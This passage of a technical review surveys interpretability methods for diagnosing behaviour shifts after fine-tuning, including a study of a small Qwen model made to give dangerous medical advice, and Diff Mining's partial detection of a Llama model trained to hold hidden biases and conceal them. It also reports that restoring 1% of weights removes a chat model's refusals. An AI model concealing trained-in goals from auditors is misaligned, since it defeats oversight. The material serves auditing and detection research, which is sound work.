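| Second-order correction | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

The more elaborate gradient methods did no better than testing the shortlist. Guided-AP did better than all of them, but mostly by improving estimates for neurons with small effects. Both Guided-AP and the plain shortlist found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP has little advantage for someone who only wants those.

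The sample in step 2 has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

They also found that averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove the errors. In two Qwen models, an attention head's errors on a task often recurred from prompt to prompt. Correcting the averages with errors learned from other prompts reduced the remaining error by 75% to 79% on facts, but increased it by 52% on names in one of the models. The latent rankings of Dupre la Tour and Mossing are averages of this kind, so they could contain similar recurring errors.

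### Evidence on SAE latents

Most of these results concern heads, neurons or whole layers. Arora and colleagues instead learn the ranking by training, and they also tested their method on latents. At each training step, the method keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Because many components change at once, the ranking can reflect interactions that single-component tests miss.

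| Remedy | Tests on SAE latents | Tests on other components |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Pythia-70M | Heads and neurons, up to Gemma 2 9B |
| Relevance propagation | Pythia-70M | Layer outputs, up to Qwen2 7B |
| Second-order correction | Two layers of GPT-2 | Heads and neurons, up to Gemma 2 9B |
| Guided-AP | None | Heads and neurons, up to Qwen3 32B |
| Learned ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Heads, neurons and layers, up to Llama 3.1 8B |

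On a grammar task in Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that relevance propagation and integrated gradients with ten steps selected sets of latents that preserved the model's performance about equally well. About 100 latents accounted for most of the performance.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors on individual latents directly. They patched about 2,500 latents in each of two GPT-2 layers on the names task. The second-order correction reduced the average error by 82% in one layer and 86% in the other, but there was little error to correct, since the uncorrected estimates already had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with the true effects. A single latent is usually a small part of the activation, so patching it is a much smaller step than replacing a whole head or layer. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that gradient estimates usually have the right sign when researchers ablate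 one latent at a time.

None of these tests on latents involved a behaviour shift. They used tasks with short, predictable answers. A misaligned completion can run to hundreds of tokens, and it is unclear whether the estimates stay as accurate over that length. Arora and colleagues applied their learned ranking to a real effect of fine-tuning, but they ranked changes in weights instead of latents. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version to their base-model values removed its refusals while preserving its other abilities. A ranking of weights can find changes in how later layers use an existing latent, as with latent C, though individual weights have no readable labels.

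## Checking an explanation with interventions and control models

Most behaviour-shift studies rely on one or two methods, so it is hard to see how token attributions, layer comparisons and latents relate to each other. Ciaperoni and colleagues applied all three to one shift in medical advice, then tested part of the explanation by patching activations between the models. They also trained a control model to help separate the effects of bad advice from those of fine-tuning in general.

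### A fall in urgent-care advice

The reference model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 24 layers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice (the updated model) and another on correct medical advice with the same settings (the control). They gave the models 150 medical prompts, 93 of which described urgent situations, and measured how often the answers recommended urgent care. The reported percentages match counts out of the 93 urgent prompts.

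The reference model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases, the updated model in 10.8% and the control in 36.6%. The updated model's 18.3-point fall has a confidence interval of 8.6 to 29.0 points, and three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds all gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%. The control's rise was not statistically significant, but its interval extends from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so correct advice may still have raised the rate substantially.

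The control also helps rule out side effects such as shorter answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, down from 496 before training. Short answers leave less room to recommend a doctor. If the correct and incorrect training answers are about equally long, the control's answers should also become shorter.

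The size of the shift depends heavily on the prompts. An earlier version of the study used only 15 prompts and reported a fall from 90% to 20%, with the threshold ε set at 50 points. The later version reported a fall of 18.3 points, which would not count as a behaviour shift under that threshold. It uses statistical significance instead, which indicates that the change is unlikely to be noise but not that it is large enough to matter.

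### The words that gained influence

The researchers used integrated gradients, with all-zero token embeddings as the baseline, to see which words in a prompt affected the answers. For each prompt, they added up each prompt token's attribution over the whole answer, then subtracted the reference model's total from the updated model's.

In the example prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution in the updated model, but "mild" had gained the most since fine-tuning. To illustrate with invented numbers, if "headache" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and "mild" from 0.1 to 0.4, "headache" still has the higher attribution, although "mild" gained three times as much. "Mild" also ranked first in all three fine-tuning runs.

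This fits a model that has learned to downplay symptoms. But if the researchers scored each model on its own answer, "mild" could instead gain attribution because the updated model's answer repeats the word. Scoring both models on the same answer would prevent this, and the paper's general protocol does specify matched targets. Researchers could test the explanation directly by deleting "mild" from the prompts and checking whether urgent-care advice recovers more in the updated model than in the reference model.

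### Locating the change with layer similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same way. As *MIPIC* (2026) explains, it compares the similarities between pairs of inputs instead of matching individual coordinates. Let hᵢ be the reference model's activation on example i after subtracting the average over all examples, and h′ᵢ the same for the updated model. The pairwise similarities are

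Kᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = h′ᵢ·h′ⱼ,

and linear CKA is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

with each sum over all pairs. The value is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same up to an overall scale.

Ciaperoni and colleagues calculated this at every layer. The early layers had hardly changed, but the last three layers had changed, with the largest difference at layer 22, the first of these. The profile across layers was nearly the same when they paraphrased the prompts or changed the fine-tuning seed (r = 0.99).

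CKA can miss important changes, though. It subtracts the average activation, which removes anything that fine-tuning adds equally to every example, so it would not detect the nearly constant trace that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning. It also ignores rotations, so if fine-tuning rotated all the activations at a layer, CKA would stay at 1 even though later layers that had not adapted would process them incorrectly.

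CKA may also identify a layer that has little to do with the behaviour. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) used CKA to identify one layer in an image model that had lost much of its robustness. Freezing that layer during fine-tuning did not help, and the robustness score fell from −38.1 to −50.1.

### Named features at layer 22

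To describe the change at layer 22 in words, the researchers trained an SAE on activations from both models, using 400 medical prompts. They ranked its latents by the difference in activation between the models. To name each of the latents that had changed most, they read the ten prompts that activated it most strongly.

The largest decreases included "Exertional & Positional Chest Pain", "Acute Injuries, Burns & Toxic Exposures" and "Cognitive, Mood & Confusion Symptoms". "Diet & Long-Term Risk Reduction" was among the increases. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppressed several acute-symptom concepts and promoted long-term ones. But "Poisoning, Overdose & Traumatic Injury Emergencies" also increased, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of urgency.

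Ranking latents by their activation in the updated model alone gave a different list. In the earlier version of the study, that list began with "Lifestyle Health Optimization", "Localized Pain" and "Acute Cardiopulmonary Emergencies". An analysis of the updated model alone will have trouble detecting latents that fine-tuning has suppressed, because they tend to be weak in that model and so rank low, and their earlier strength can be seen only in the reference model.

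The researchers also searched the fine-tuning data for examples that might have taught the behaviour. They computed the gradient of the loss on one harmful answer with respect to the fine-tuned parameters, did the same for every training example, and ranked the examples by how closely their gradients aligned with that of the harmful answer. The top example attributed shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, to anxiety or muscle strain. The rest of the top ten also advised delay. But because the dataset consists of bad medical advice, ten random examples might show much the same pattern, so the top ten need to be compared with a random sample.

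### Patching between the models

Ciaperoni and colleagues also used activation patching, because none of these findings shows that a difference affects the advice. At each step of an answer, they replaced the updated model's activation at layer 22 with the reference model's activation for the same text. They repeated this with layer 3 as an off-target layer, in the reverse direction, and on the control.

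| Model writing the answer | Activations patched in | Urgent-care advice | Out of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 29.0% | 27 |
| Updated | None | 10.8% | 10 |
| Control | None | 36.6% | 34 |
| Updated | Reference, layer 22 | 22.6% | 21 |
| Updated | Reference, layer 3 | 7.5% | 7 |
| Reference | Updated, layer 22 | 10.8% | 10 |
| Control | Reference, layer 22 | 28.0% | 26 |

Patching layer 22 restored 11 of the 17 lost recommendations, or about 65%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.2 to 20.4 points. Full recovery would be a gain of 18.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to full recovery. Patched versions of all three fine-tuning runs reached 22.6% to 23.7%, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

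A language model also graded the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The reference model scored 3.57, the updated model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73. Recovery was complete by this measure, but an answer can be safer in general and still fail to tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital. Counting recommendations on 93 prompts is also coarse. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores a patch by how much it changes the difference in log-probability between a good and a bad answer, which can reveal small effects even when the written answer stays the same.

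### What the patch says about layer 22

In a transformer, a layer's activations carry forward the results of every earlier layer, so the off-target result doesn't necessarily show that layer 22 has a special role. If the patch replaced the activation at every token, the patched model in effect used layers 1 to 22 from the reference model and only layers 23 and 24 from the updated one. Patching at layer 3 keeps 21 of the updated model's 24 layers, so it would probably have less effect no matter where the important change was.

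Read this way, the forward and reverse patches fill in a small table of combinations:

| Source of layers 1–22 | Layers 23–24 from reference | Layers 23–24 from updated |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 29.0% | 22.6% |
| Updated | 10.8% | 10.8% |

Replacing the reference model's first 22 layers with the updated model's lowers the rate by 18.3 points when the last two layers come from the reference model, and by 11.8 points when they come from the updated model. Replacing the last two layers lowers the rate by 6.5 points, a difference of only six prompts, when the first 22 come from the reference model, and doesn't change it when they come from the updated model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to test whether late changes depend on what the earlier layers have done. Here most of the shift was present by layer 22, but it could have arisen at any layer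 up to that point.

*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the place where information starts to affect the behaviour from the weights that produced it. One could narrow down the source by patching at every layer and looking for a sudden rise in recovery. Layers 20 and 21 would be much more informative controls than layer 3.

The control model's results support this reading. Patching lowered its rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the reference model's 29.0%. The fall was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if patching makes any fine-tuned copy behave more like the reference model. Ciaperoni and colleagues take the lack of a rise in the control's rate as evidence that the effect is specific to the harmful shift. The lack of a rise does rule out the possibility that disturbing layer 22 makes a model recommend urgent care more often regardless of what is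 patched in.

### Why the patch does not confirm the named features

The patch replaces the whole activation at layer 22, including every latent and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the urgent-care rate recovers, any part of the activation could be responsible. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore describe the link between the suppressed concepts and the behaviour as correlational in their transition report, a structured summary they prepared for the update.

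*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a case in which one layer held most of what a model had learned from fine-tuning, but the interpretable part of that layer held almost none of it. Fine-tuning had improved the model's accuracy, and the researchers had identified a plane in the layer's activations with a clear geometric meaning. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in that plane into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions chosen from the raw difference between the two models raised it to 73.0%.

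Researchers could test the medical features in the same way by restoring only the suppressed latents to their reference strengths and checking whether urgent-care advice recovers more than it does when they restore random latents.

The researchers tried steering at layer 22 with a direction from a linear classifier, which used activations to distinguish the two models' responses with over 90% accuracy. Subtracting this direction moved the updated model's answers towards appropriate advice, but the transition report describes the improvement only in words and gives no urgent-care rate. The direction also has no label for what it represents, and it separates the models by any difference between their responses, including style. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* describes the same difficulty in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, where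 directions could steer the behaviour but were hard to interpret.

### Layer similarity in larger models

Ciaperoni and colleagues extended their tests to larger models, including a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and Steerling-8B. In the larger models, ordinary linear CKA pointed to the last layer. This is common after fine-tuning, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CKA often drops sharply at the last layer of image models too. The result at the last layer is not very informative, because almost nothing follows that layer except the step that turns activations into token probabilities. Patching there would therefore restore the reference model's behaviour nearly by construction.

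A whitened version of CKA, which first rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, gave a different layer. The two can disagree because, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes, ordinary linear CKA is sensitive to the relative scale of features. Suppose a layer has two independent directions, one contributing 100 units of variance and the other 1. If fine-tuning replaces the weak direction with an unrelated one, CKA is

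100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999,

so the layer looks unchanged. With both directions scaled to 1, the value is 1/2. A weak direction may still control the behaviour if later layers respond to it strongly, but whitening can also magnify directions that contain only noise. It needs more examples than dimensions, or a restriction to the main directions. Otherwise it can make any two sets of activations look identical.

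The number of examples also affects ordinary CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the uncorrected measure finds similarity even between random matrices when there are many dimensions per example. For n examples and p independent dimensions, unrelated noise scores about p/(p + n). Activations in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model have 896 dimensions, so 150 examples of noise with that many dimensions would score about 0.86. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they vary along fewer directions. It affects comparisons between models of different widths more than comparisons between layers of one model.

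The apparent location of the change depends partly on the similarity measure a researcher chooses. Patching at each candidate layer is a better way to decide between the layers.

### Requirements for explaining a shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues use the medical study to argue that the change itself should be the thing an explanation is about. An account of the updated model alone cannot show whether a feature was there before fine-tuning. Even a difference between two models might reflect ordinary training drift, so the explanation also has to be tied to the particular intervention. They propose ten requirements, which the medical study meets to varying degrees:

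| Requirement | What an explanation should provide | Medical study |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | The same prompts, probes or features for both models | Largely met |
| Localisation | Specific layers, heads or circuits | A late layer, but not the source of the change |
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that follow the behaviour, not ones that occur without it | No control results for tokens or latents |
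| Robustness | Similar results with other seeds and prompts | Met for the layer profile |
| Specificity | A control fine-tune that rules out generic drift | Met for the behaviour |
| Causal test | Interventions that change the behaviour | Met for the layer, not for the concepts |
| Operability | A way to correct the behaviour with little damage elsewhere | Steering helped, side effects unmeasured |
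| Onset | The point in training when the change appeared | Not examined |
| Traceability | Links from each claim to data, prompts and settings | Code and models released |
| Calibrated claims | A clear line between correlation and causal evidence | Mostly met |

The gap in contrastive relevance is probably the most important. The transition report uses the control model for the urgent-care rate and the patching test, but not for the token attributions, the CKA profile or the SAE features. Fine-tuning on correct advice might also give "mild" more influence or weaken the chest-pain latent. If it did, those changes would not explain a fall in urgent-care advice that does not occur in the control. The control model already exists, so these comparisons would be easy to add.

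The transition report is meant to help a developer decide whether to release an update, or an auditor investigate one afterwards. It also lists evidence relevant to the EU AI Act and other rules. An earlier version stated that the shift required a new conformity assessment under the Act. The later version leaves that question to legal judgement because the Act's definition of a substantial modification sets no numerical threshold.

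### Whether evaluation is enough

Ciaperoni and colleagues discuss the objection that developers can detect and study shifts by testing behaviour, without looking inside the model. They reply that such tests describe a shift but do not predict the next one or support a targeted correction.

Their own study partly supports the objection. Its best evidence that the bad advice caused the fall comes from comparing the updated model's answers with the control's, which requires no access to activations. The internal methods also identified a late layer where the change is present and a direction for steering. The study did not use them to predict how the model would behave on new prompts or after another update, so the claimed advantage in prediction remains untested.

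*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on the behaviours of single models. An agent read a transcript and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and the researchers ran each edit to check. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, but none of them beat an agent that only read the transcript. The tools' descriptions usually covered the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already visible, but almost never included a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for behaviour with less obvious causes.

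Kempf and colleagues had a language model compare two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and summarise the differences, then compared its findings with those of an SAE-based method. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but only the language-model method detected that the misaligned Qwen model's answers had become much shorter. This is limited evidence against internal methods, because neither method used the activations of the models being compared. The SAE belonged to a third model that read their answers.

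Reading outputs failed for one model in the same study. The model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but it almost never expressed this on the test prompts, and both methods missed it. Access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption, though nobody tested this. Anthropic similarly notes that standard evaluations can only test for risks that someone has already thought of.

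Another objection is that existing methods for comparing models already suffice, and several earlier studies do meet some of the requirements better than the medical study does. Vetter and colleagues ranked latents by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice, so their control applied to the features themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested individual latents in both directions and then used them to reduce misalignment in new training runs. The requirements are therefore most useful as a checklist for spotting missing tests.

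Ciaperoni and colleagues argue more convincingly that explaining the updated model alone is not enough, but they overstate this by writing that causal interventions are unavailable without a reference model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found effective latents by comparing good and bad answers from one model, and anyone can steer or ablate such a latent. A developer who only wants to suppress the behaviour may need nothing more. Showing that an update introduced the behaviour requires the earlier model, and attributing it to the harmful content of the training data also requires a control model.

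## What the methods cost to run

Researchers train an SAE, a crosscoder or a model such as Steerling-8B once, but they have to rank the latents, steer with the best candidates and grade the resulting answers for every behaviour shift they investigate. The choice between attribution and activation differences mainly affects the ranking, which is one of the steps that take the least computation.

### Training a dictionary or an interpretable model

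Minder and colleagues give a breakdown for their crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, each with one layer's activations from two versions of the model:

- 16 hours on an H100 GPU to collect activations, 8 for each version
- 10 hours on an A100, an older GPU, to train the crosscoder
- 6 H100 hours for latent scaling, the test for latents that only look new
- 6 H100 hours to find the passages that activate each latent most

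The total is 38 GPU-hours, of which training the crosscoder takes only about a quarter. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is 150% to 200% higher, or roughly 95 to 115 GPU-hours. The activations also need considerable storage. Each one in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so at 2 bytes per number, 100 million tokens take up 461 GB per model.

A crosscoder describes one pair of models, so each update requires a new one. An SAE trained on the reference model can be reused for many updates if its directions still fit. Researchers can also adapt an existing SAE. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took public SAEs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and trained them further on versions of those models that also process images. They used activations from 50,000 image-question pairs and ran one job per layer on eight A100s. SAEs trained from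 scratch on the same amount of data reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Large dictionaries need a lot of memory. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the decoder directions for 2 million latents take up about 16 GB at 2 bytes per number, as much as the language model itself. The encoder takes up about another 16 GB. Ranking by activation uses only the encoder, and OpenAI's attribution formula uses only the decoder, so neither method has to load both.

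Steerling-8B took far more compute. Madsen and colleagues labelled over a trillion tokens with concepts, then pre-trained the model on 320 A100s for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours. Any language model of this size would have needed most of those GPU-hours, since the concept module holds only 4% of the parameters. In smaller training runs across a thousandfold range of compute, adding the module made predictions slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. A developer already training a model would therefore mainly have to add the labelling and accept a small loss of performance, while one who wants to explain an existing model would have to train a replacement.

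### Ranking two million latents

In the health case study of Dupre la Tour and Mossing, there were 35 pairs of answers, or 70 completions. An exact test of 2 million latents, ablating one at a time, takes

2,000,000 × 70 = 140 million forward passes.

This count is based on ablating a latent at all prompt tokens in a single pass. Testing each token separately, as in their formula, would take 2.8 billion passes for 20-token prompts. Storing the results of the layers before the ablation would roughly halve the computation in either case.

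Attribution takes 70 forward passes and 70 backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 210 forward passes, about 670,000 times fewer than the exact test needs. At 20 forward passes a second, the exact test would run for 81 days and attribution for about 10 seconds. Attribution also calculates the dot products with all 2 million directions. For activations of 4,096 numbers, one set of dot products for one token takes about as much arithmetic as running an 8-billion-parameter model on that token, so this hardly changes the comparison.

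Activation differences take even less compute. Ranking latents on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used takes 88 forward passes, 44 on each model, and no backward passes. The two models do not have to be in memory together, because researchers can save each latent's average from one before loading the other. Running only forward passes also saves memory, because a backward pass needs the stored intermediate results from every layer it passes through.

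Attribution has a further cost that these counts leave out. Someone has to find prompts with both a good and a bad answer, which means sampling answers and grading them. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers to a prompt, the expected number of samples needed to see both kinds is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1.

Finding one pair takes about 10 graded answers for a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time and about 100 for one that occurs 1% of the time. Assuming the rate is the same for every prompt, finding 35 pairs would take about 350 graded answers in the first case and 3,500 in the second.

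### Steering and grading

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with their top 100 latents in two directions. Suppose researchers do this at a single strength and grade one answer to each of 44 prompts. They need

100 × 2 × 44 = 8,800 answers.

The table compares the steps by the number of tokens the model has to process. It assumes prompts of 20 tokens and answers of 200, and counts each token in a backward pass as two. The row for finding pairs assumes that the behaviour occurs in 10% of answers.

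| Step | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 88 prompts | 1,760 |
| Attribution | 70 completions, forward and backward | 46,200 |
| Finding 35 pairs | 354 sampled answers | 78,000 |
| Steering with 100 latents | 8,800 sampled answers | 1.9 million |
| Exact ablation of every latent | 140 million completions | 31 billion |

Under these assumptions, steering with 100 latents takes about 40 times as much compute as attribution and 1,100 times as much as ranking by activation. The gap in running time is probably larger, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. Grading requires a model such as GPT-5 to process another 6 million tokens, if each request contains 700 tokens of instructions and text.

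A better shortlist therefore saves more tokens than a less compute-intensive ranking. Steering with one latent in both directions takes about 19,000 tokens. Attribution, including the search for pairs, takes about 122,000 more tokens than activation differences, so it saves tokens overall if it lets researchers test at least seven fewer latents. For comparison, Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 latents from their activation ranking. Attribution has to spare researchers more tests when a behaviour is rare, because finding pairs for one that occurs 1% of the time takes as many tokens as steering with 40 latents.

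The estimate of 44 answers per latent is also too low for precise results. At a true misalignment rate of 10%, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect. Reducing it to 1 point takes 900 answers per latent and direction, or 180,000 in total. This is a good reason to screen candidates in two rounds, with a small sample for all of them and a large one for those that seem to work.

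Zhang and Wang measured a similar imbalance in a different task. They scored the connections between components in two small models, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Scoring took 1.6 to 8.8 seconds, depending on the model and method. Checking whether the selected connections reproduced the model's behaviour took another 12 to 24 minutes, regardless of the scoring method.

### The price of more accurate attribution

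The second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way, takes nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching. On an L40S GPU, Zhang and Wang measured the time per prompt for all components:

| Model | Attribution patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.1 s | 8.9 s |

For models with 8 billion parameters or more, the correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. Integrated gradients was not run at this size, but it would take an estimated 25 GPU-days or so (about 600 GPU-hours) per task. This estimate is for a version that follows a separate path for each attention head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 forward and backward passes for every prompt.

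The correction is less necessary than it looks from that comparison. Patching all 1,024 heads exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, less than a tenth of the work of integrated gradients with a separate path per head. Zhang and Wang had to do this patching anyway to measure the errors. Integrated gradients in that form is therefore a poor choice whenever exact patching is possible. The correction is still much faster than either method because it handles all the heads in one calculation, but this also means that each head's correction includes some of its interactions with the others.

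Correcting only the estimates that the reliability score flags can reduce the compute further. For GPT-2 on the names task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% to 19% of the components but lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%.

Exact testing is impractical with millions of latents, but integrated gradients can be feasible if all the latents move along the path together. Ten steps for OpenAI's 70 completions would take 700 forward and backward passes, or about 460,000 tokens by the earlier count. That is a quarter of what steering with 100 latents takes. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to stay with the plain formula in this setting.

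### Diff Mining

Some questions about an update don't require looking at activations at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the probabilities that the two models give to possible next tokens. With their recommended settings, the procedure is:

1. Run both models on the opening 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, subtract the reference model's logit from the updated model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
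3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists over all 30,000 positions, and rank the tokens by this count.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so log-probabilities would give the same lists. The comparison can reveal changes that rarely show up in written answers. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it, but its log-probability has risen by 6.9.

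The whole procedure processes 60,000 tokens and takes a similar amount of compute to attribution in OpenAI's setting. It needs no dictionary, gradients or graded answers. In tests on one model, the results remained good with about ten positions per text or a few hundred texts, so the procedure could use even less compute.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking. In earlier work, ADL's traces had faded when the fine-tuning data also contained ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to a 2:1 ratio of ordinary text to false facts, and an agent given its tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. These tests used the logit-lens version of ADL, but Patchscope had given better results in the original ADL study, so Diff Mining's advantage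 over the best version of ADL may be smaller.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. The model was first trained on false claims about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained to conceal its biases. One run of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one bias, ranked 5th, and "chocolate" ranked 8th. The most frequent token was "AI", which fits the theme all 52 biases share.

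The researchers had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them, which made their task easier than an auditor's. Someone who saw only "chocolate" would still have to discover that the bias concerns recipes, and words such as "math" and "JavaScript" would hardly stand out. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up "odds", which relates to a bias about how to write probabilities.

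When fine-tuning covers several subjects, a single ranking mixes them, so Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was mainly about baking and another mainly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

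Diff Mining is a good first step for finding out what an update was about. It can be used instead of activation differences to find changes, but it cannot replace attribution because it does not identify a latent to steer or ablate. It is also likely to work less well for behaviours without a typical vocabulary, such as agreeing too readily.

### What each method needs access to

Limited access can rule out a method regardless of how much compute it needs. When the GPT-4o update became sycophantic, outside users could read its answers but could not compute gradients or record activations. Even Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which a text-only service does not return, and it requires both models to split text into the same tokens. With text alone, outsiders can still sample answers from both versions and have a language model summarise the differences, as Kempf and colleagues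 did.

Activation differences and crosscoders require a well-behaved earlier version of the model, and attribution requires prompts with both good and bad answers. A developer has the weights but may lack either of these. Steering and ablation also require the ability to change activations while the model runs.

The table leaves out steering and grading, which add a similar cost to any method whose candidates need a causal test.

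| Method | One-off cost | Cost of each analysis | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | An SAE | Forward passes on two models | Activations of both models |
| Crosscoder | About 38 GPU-hours per pair at 2 billion parameters | Comparing the lengths of directions | Activations of both models |
| ADL | None | 20,000 forward passes on 5 tokens each | Activations of both models |
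| Attribution | An SAE | A forward and a backward pass per completion | Activations and gradients of one model, good and bad completions |
| Second-order correction | As for attribution | About 3 times attribution | As for attribution |
| Exact ablation | An SAE | A forward pass per latent and completion | Editable activations of one model, good and bad completions |
| Steerling-8B | 161,000 GPU-hours, plus labelling | Forward passes | A model built with named concepts |
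| Diff Mining | None | 2,000 forward passes on 30 tokens each | Scores for all next tokens from both models |

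## How readable the results are and whether the labels can be trusted

Most of these methods produce a ranked list of latents with short labels. Checking the evidence behind every label takes a long time, so developers and auditors largely have to rely on the labels themselves. A wrong label can lead them to misunderstand a behaviour shift even when the ranking is correct.

### Where labels come from

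Researchers label latents from three kinds of evidence:

- Top-activating text. A language model summarises the passages that activate the latent most, as for the labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. These labels describe what the latent responds to.
- Promoted tokens. The logit lens supplies the tokens that the latent's direction promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also uses the tokens that become more likely when researchers amplify the latent. These labels describe what the latent makes the model write, but they may miss properties that no word expresses, such as a token's position in the text.
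- Steered text. Researchers add the direction while the model writes, and a person or a language model describes what changed. This can reveal effects on whole answers, but the result depends on the prompts and the steering strength.

A latent can get different labels depending on whether the label is based on the inputs that activate it, the tokens it promotes, or the effects of steering with it. Suppose a latent is most active when users describe symptoms, its direction promotes "doctor" and "consult", and strong steering makes the model refuse to answer anything. "Symptom descriptions", "referral to a doctor" and "refusal" would all be accurate labels. If fine-tuning weakens this latent, a reader who sees "symptom descriptions" may conclude that the model has stopped noticing symptoms, while one who sees "referral to a doctor" may conclude that it notices them but no longer recommends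 help.

All three kinds of evidence were consistent for OpenAI's "provocative" latent, but Arad and colleagues found few latents that both activate on a word and make the model produce it.

A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), trains a language model to write a description straight from a latent's direction. Its main score measures agreement with existing Neuronpedia labels, so a high score doesn't show that a description is correct.

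### Labels that fail on new text

*SharedSAE* (2026) scores labels on clarity, purity and faithfulness. Clarity is high when the label correctly identifies what activates the latent, and purity is high when the label does not also fit unrelated activations. Faithfulness is high when intervening on the latent changes the behaviour the label describes.

One way to test a label's clarity is to write new text that fits it and check whether the text activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two Neuronpedia labels that fail this test. One latent is labelled "web development instructions" but responds to code in the programming language Dart, and text written to fit the label did not activate it. Another has a label about third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantage of the paper's own labelling method, so they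 don't indicate how common such errors are.

A label can also accurately describe the passages it was based on but fail on other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia labels for Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful here because software can convert it between its Latin and Cyrillic scripts without changing a word. Karne selected latents that were active at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described meaning, such as "political leaders". The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

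| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

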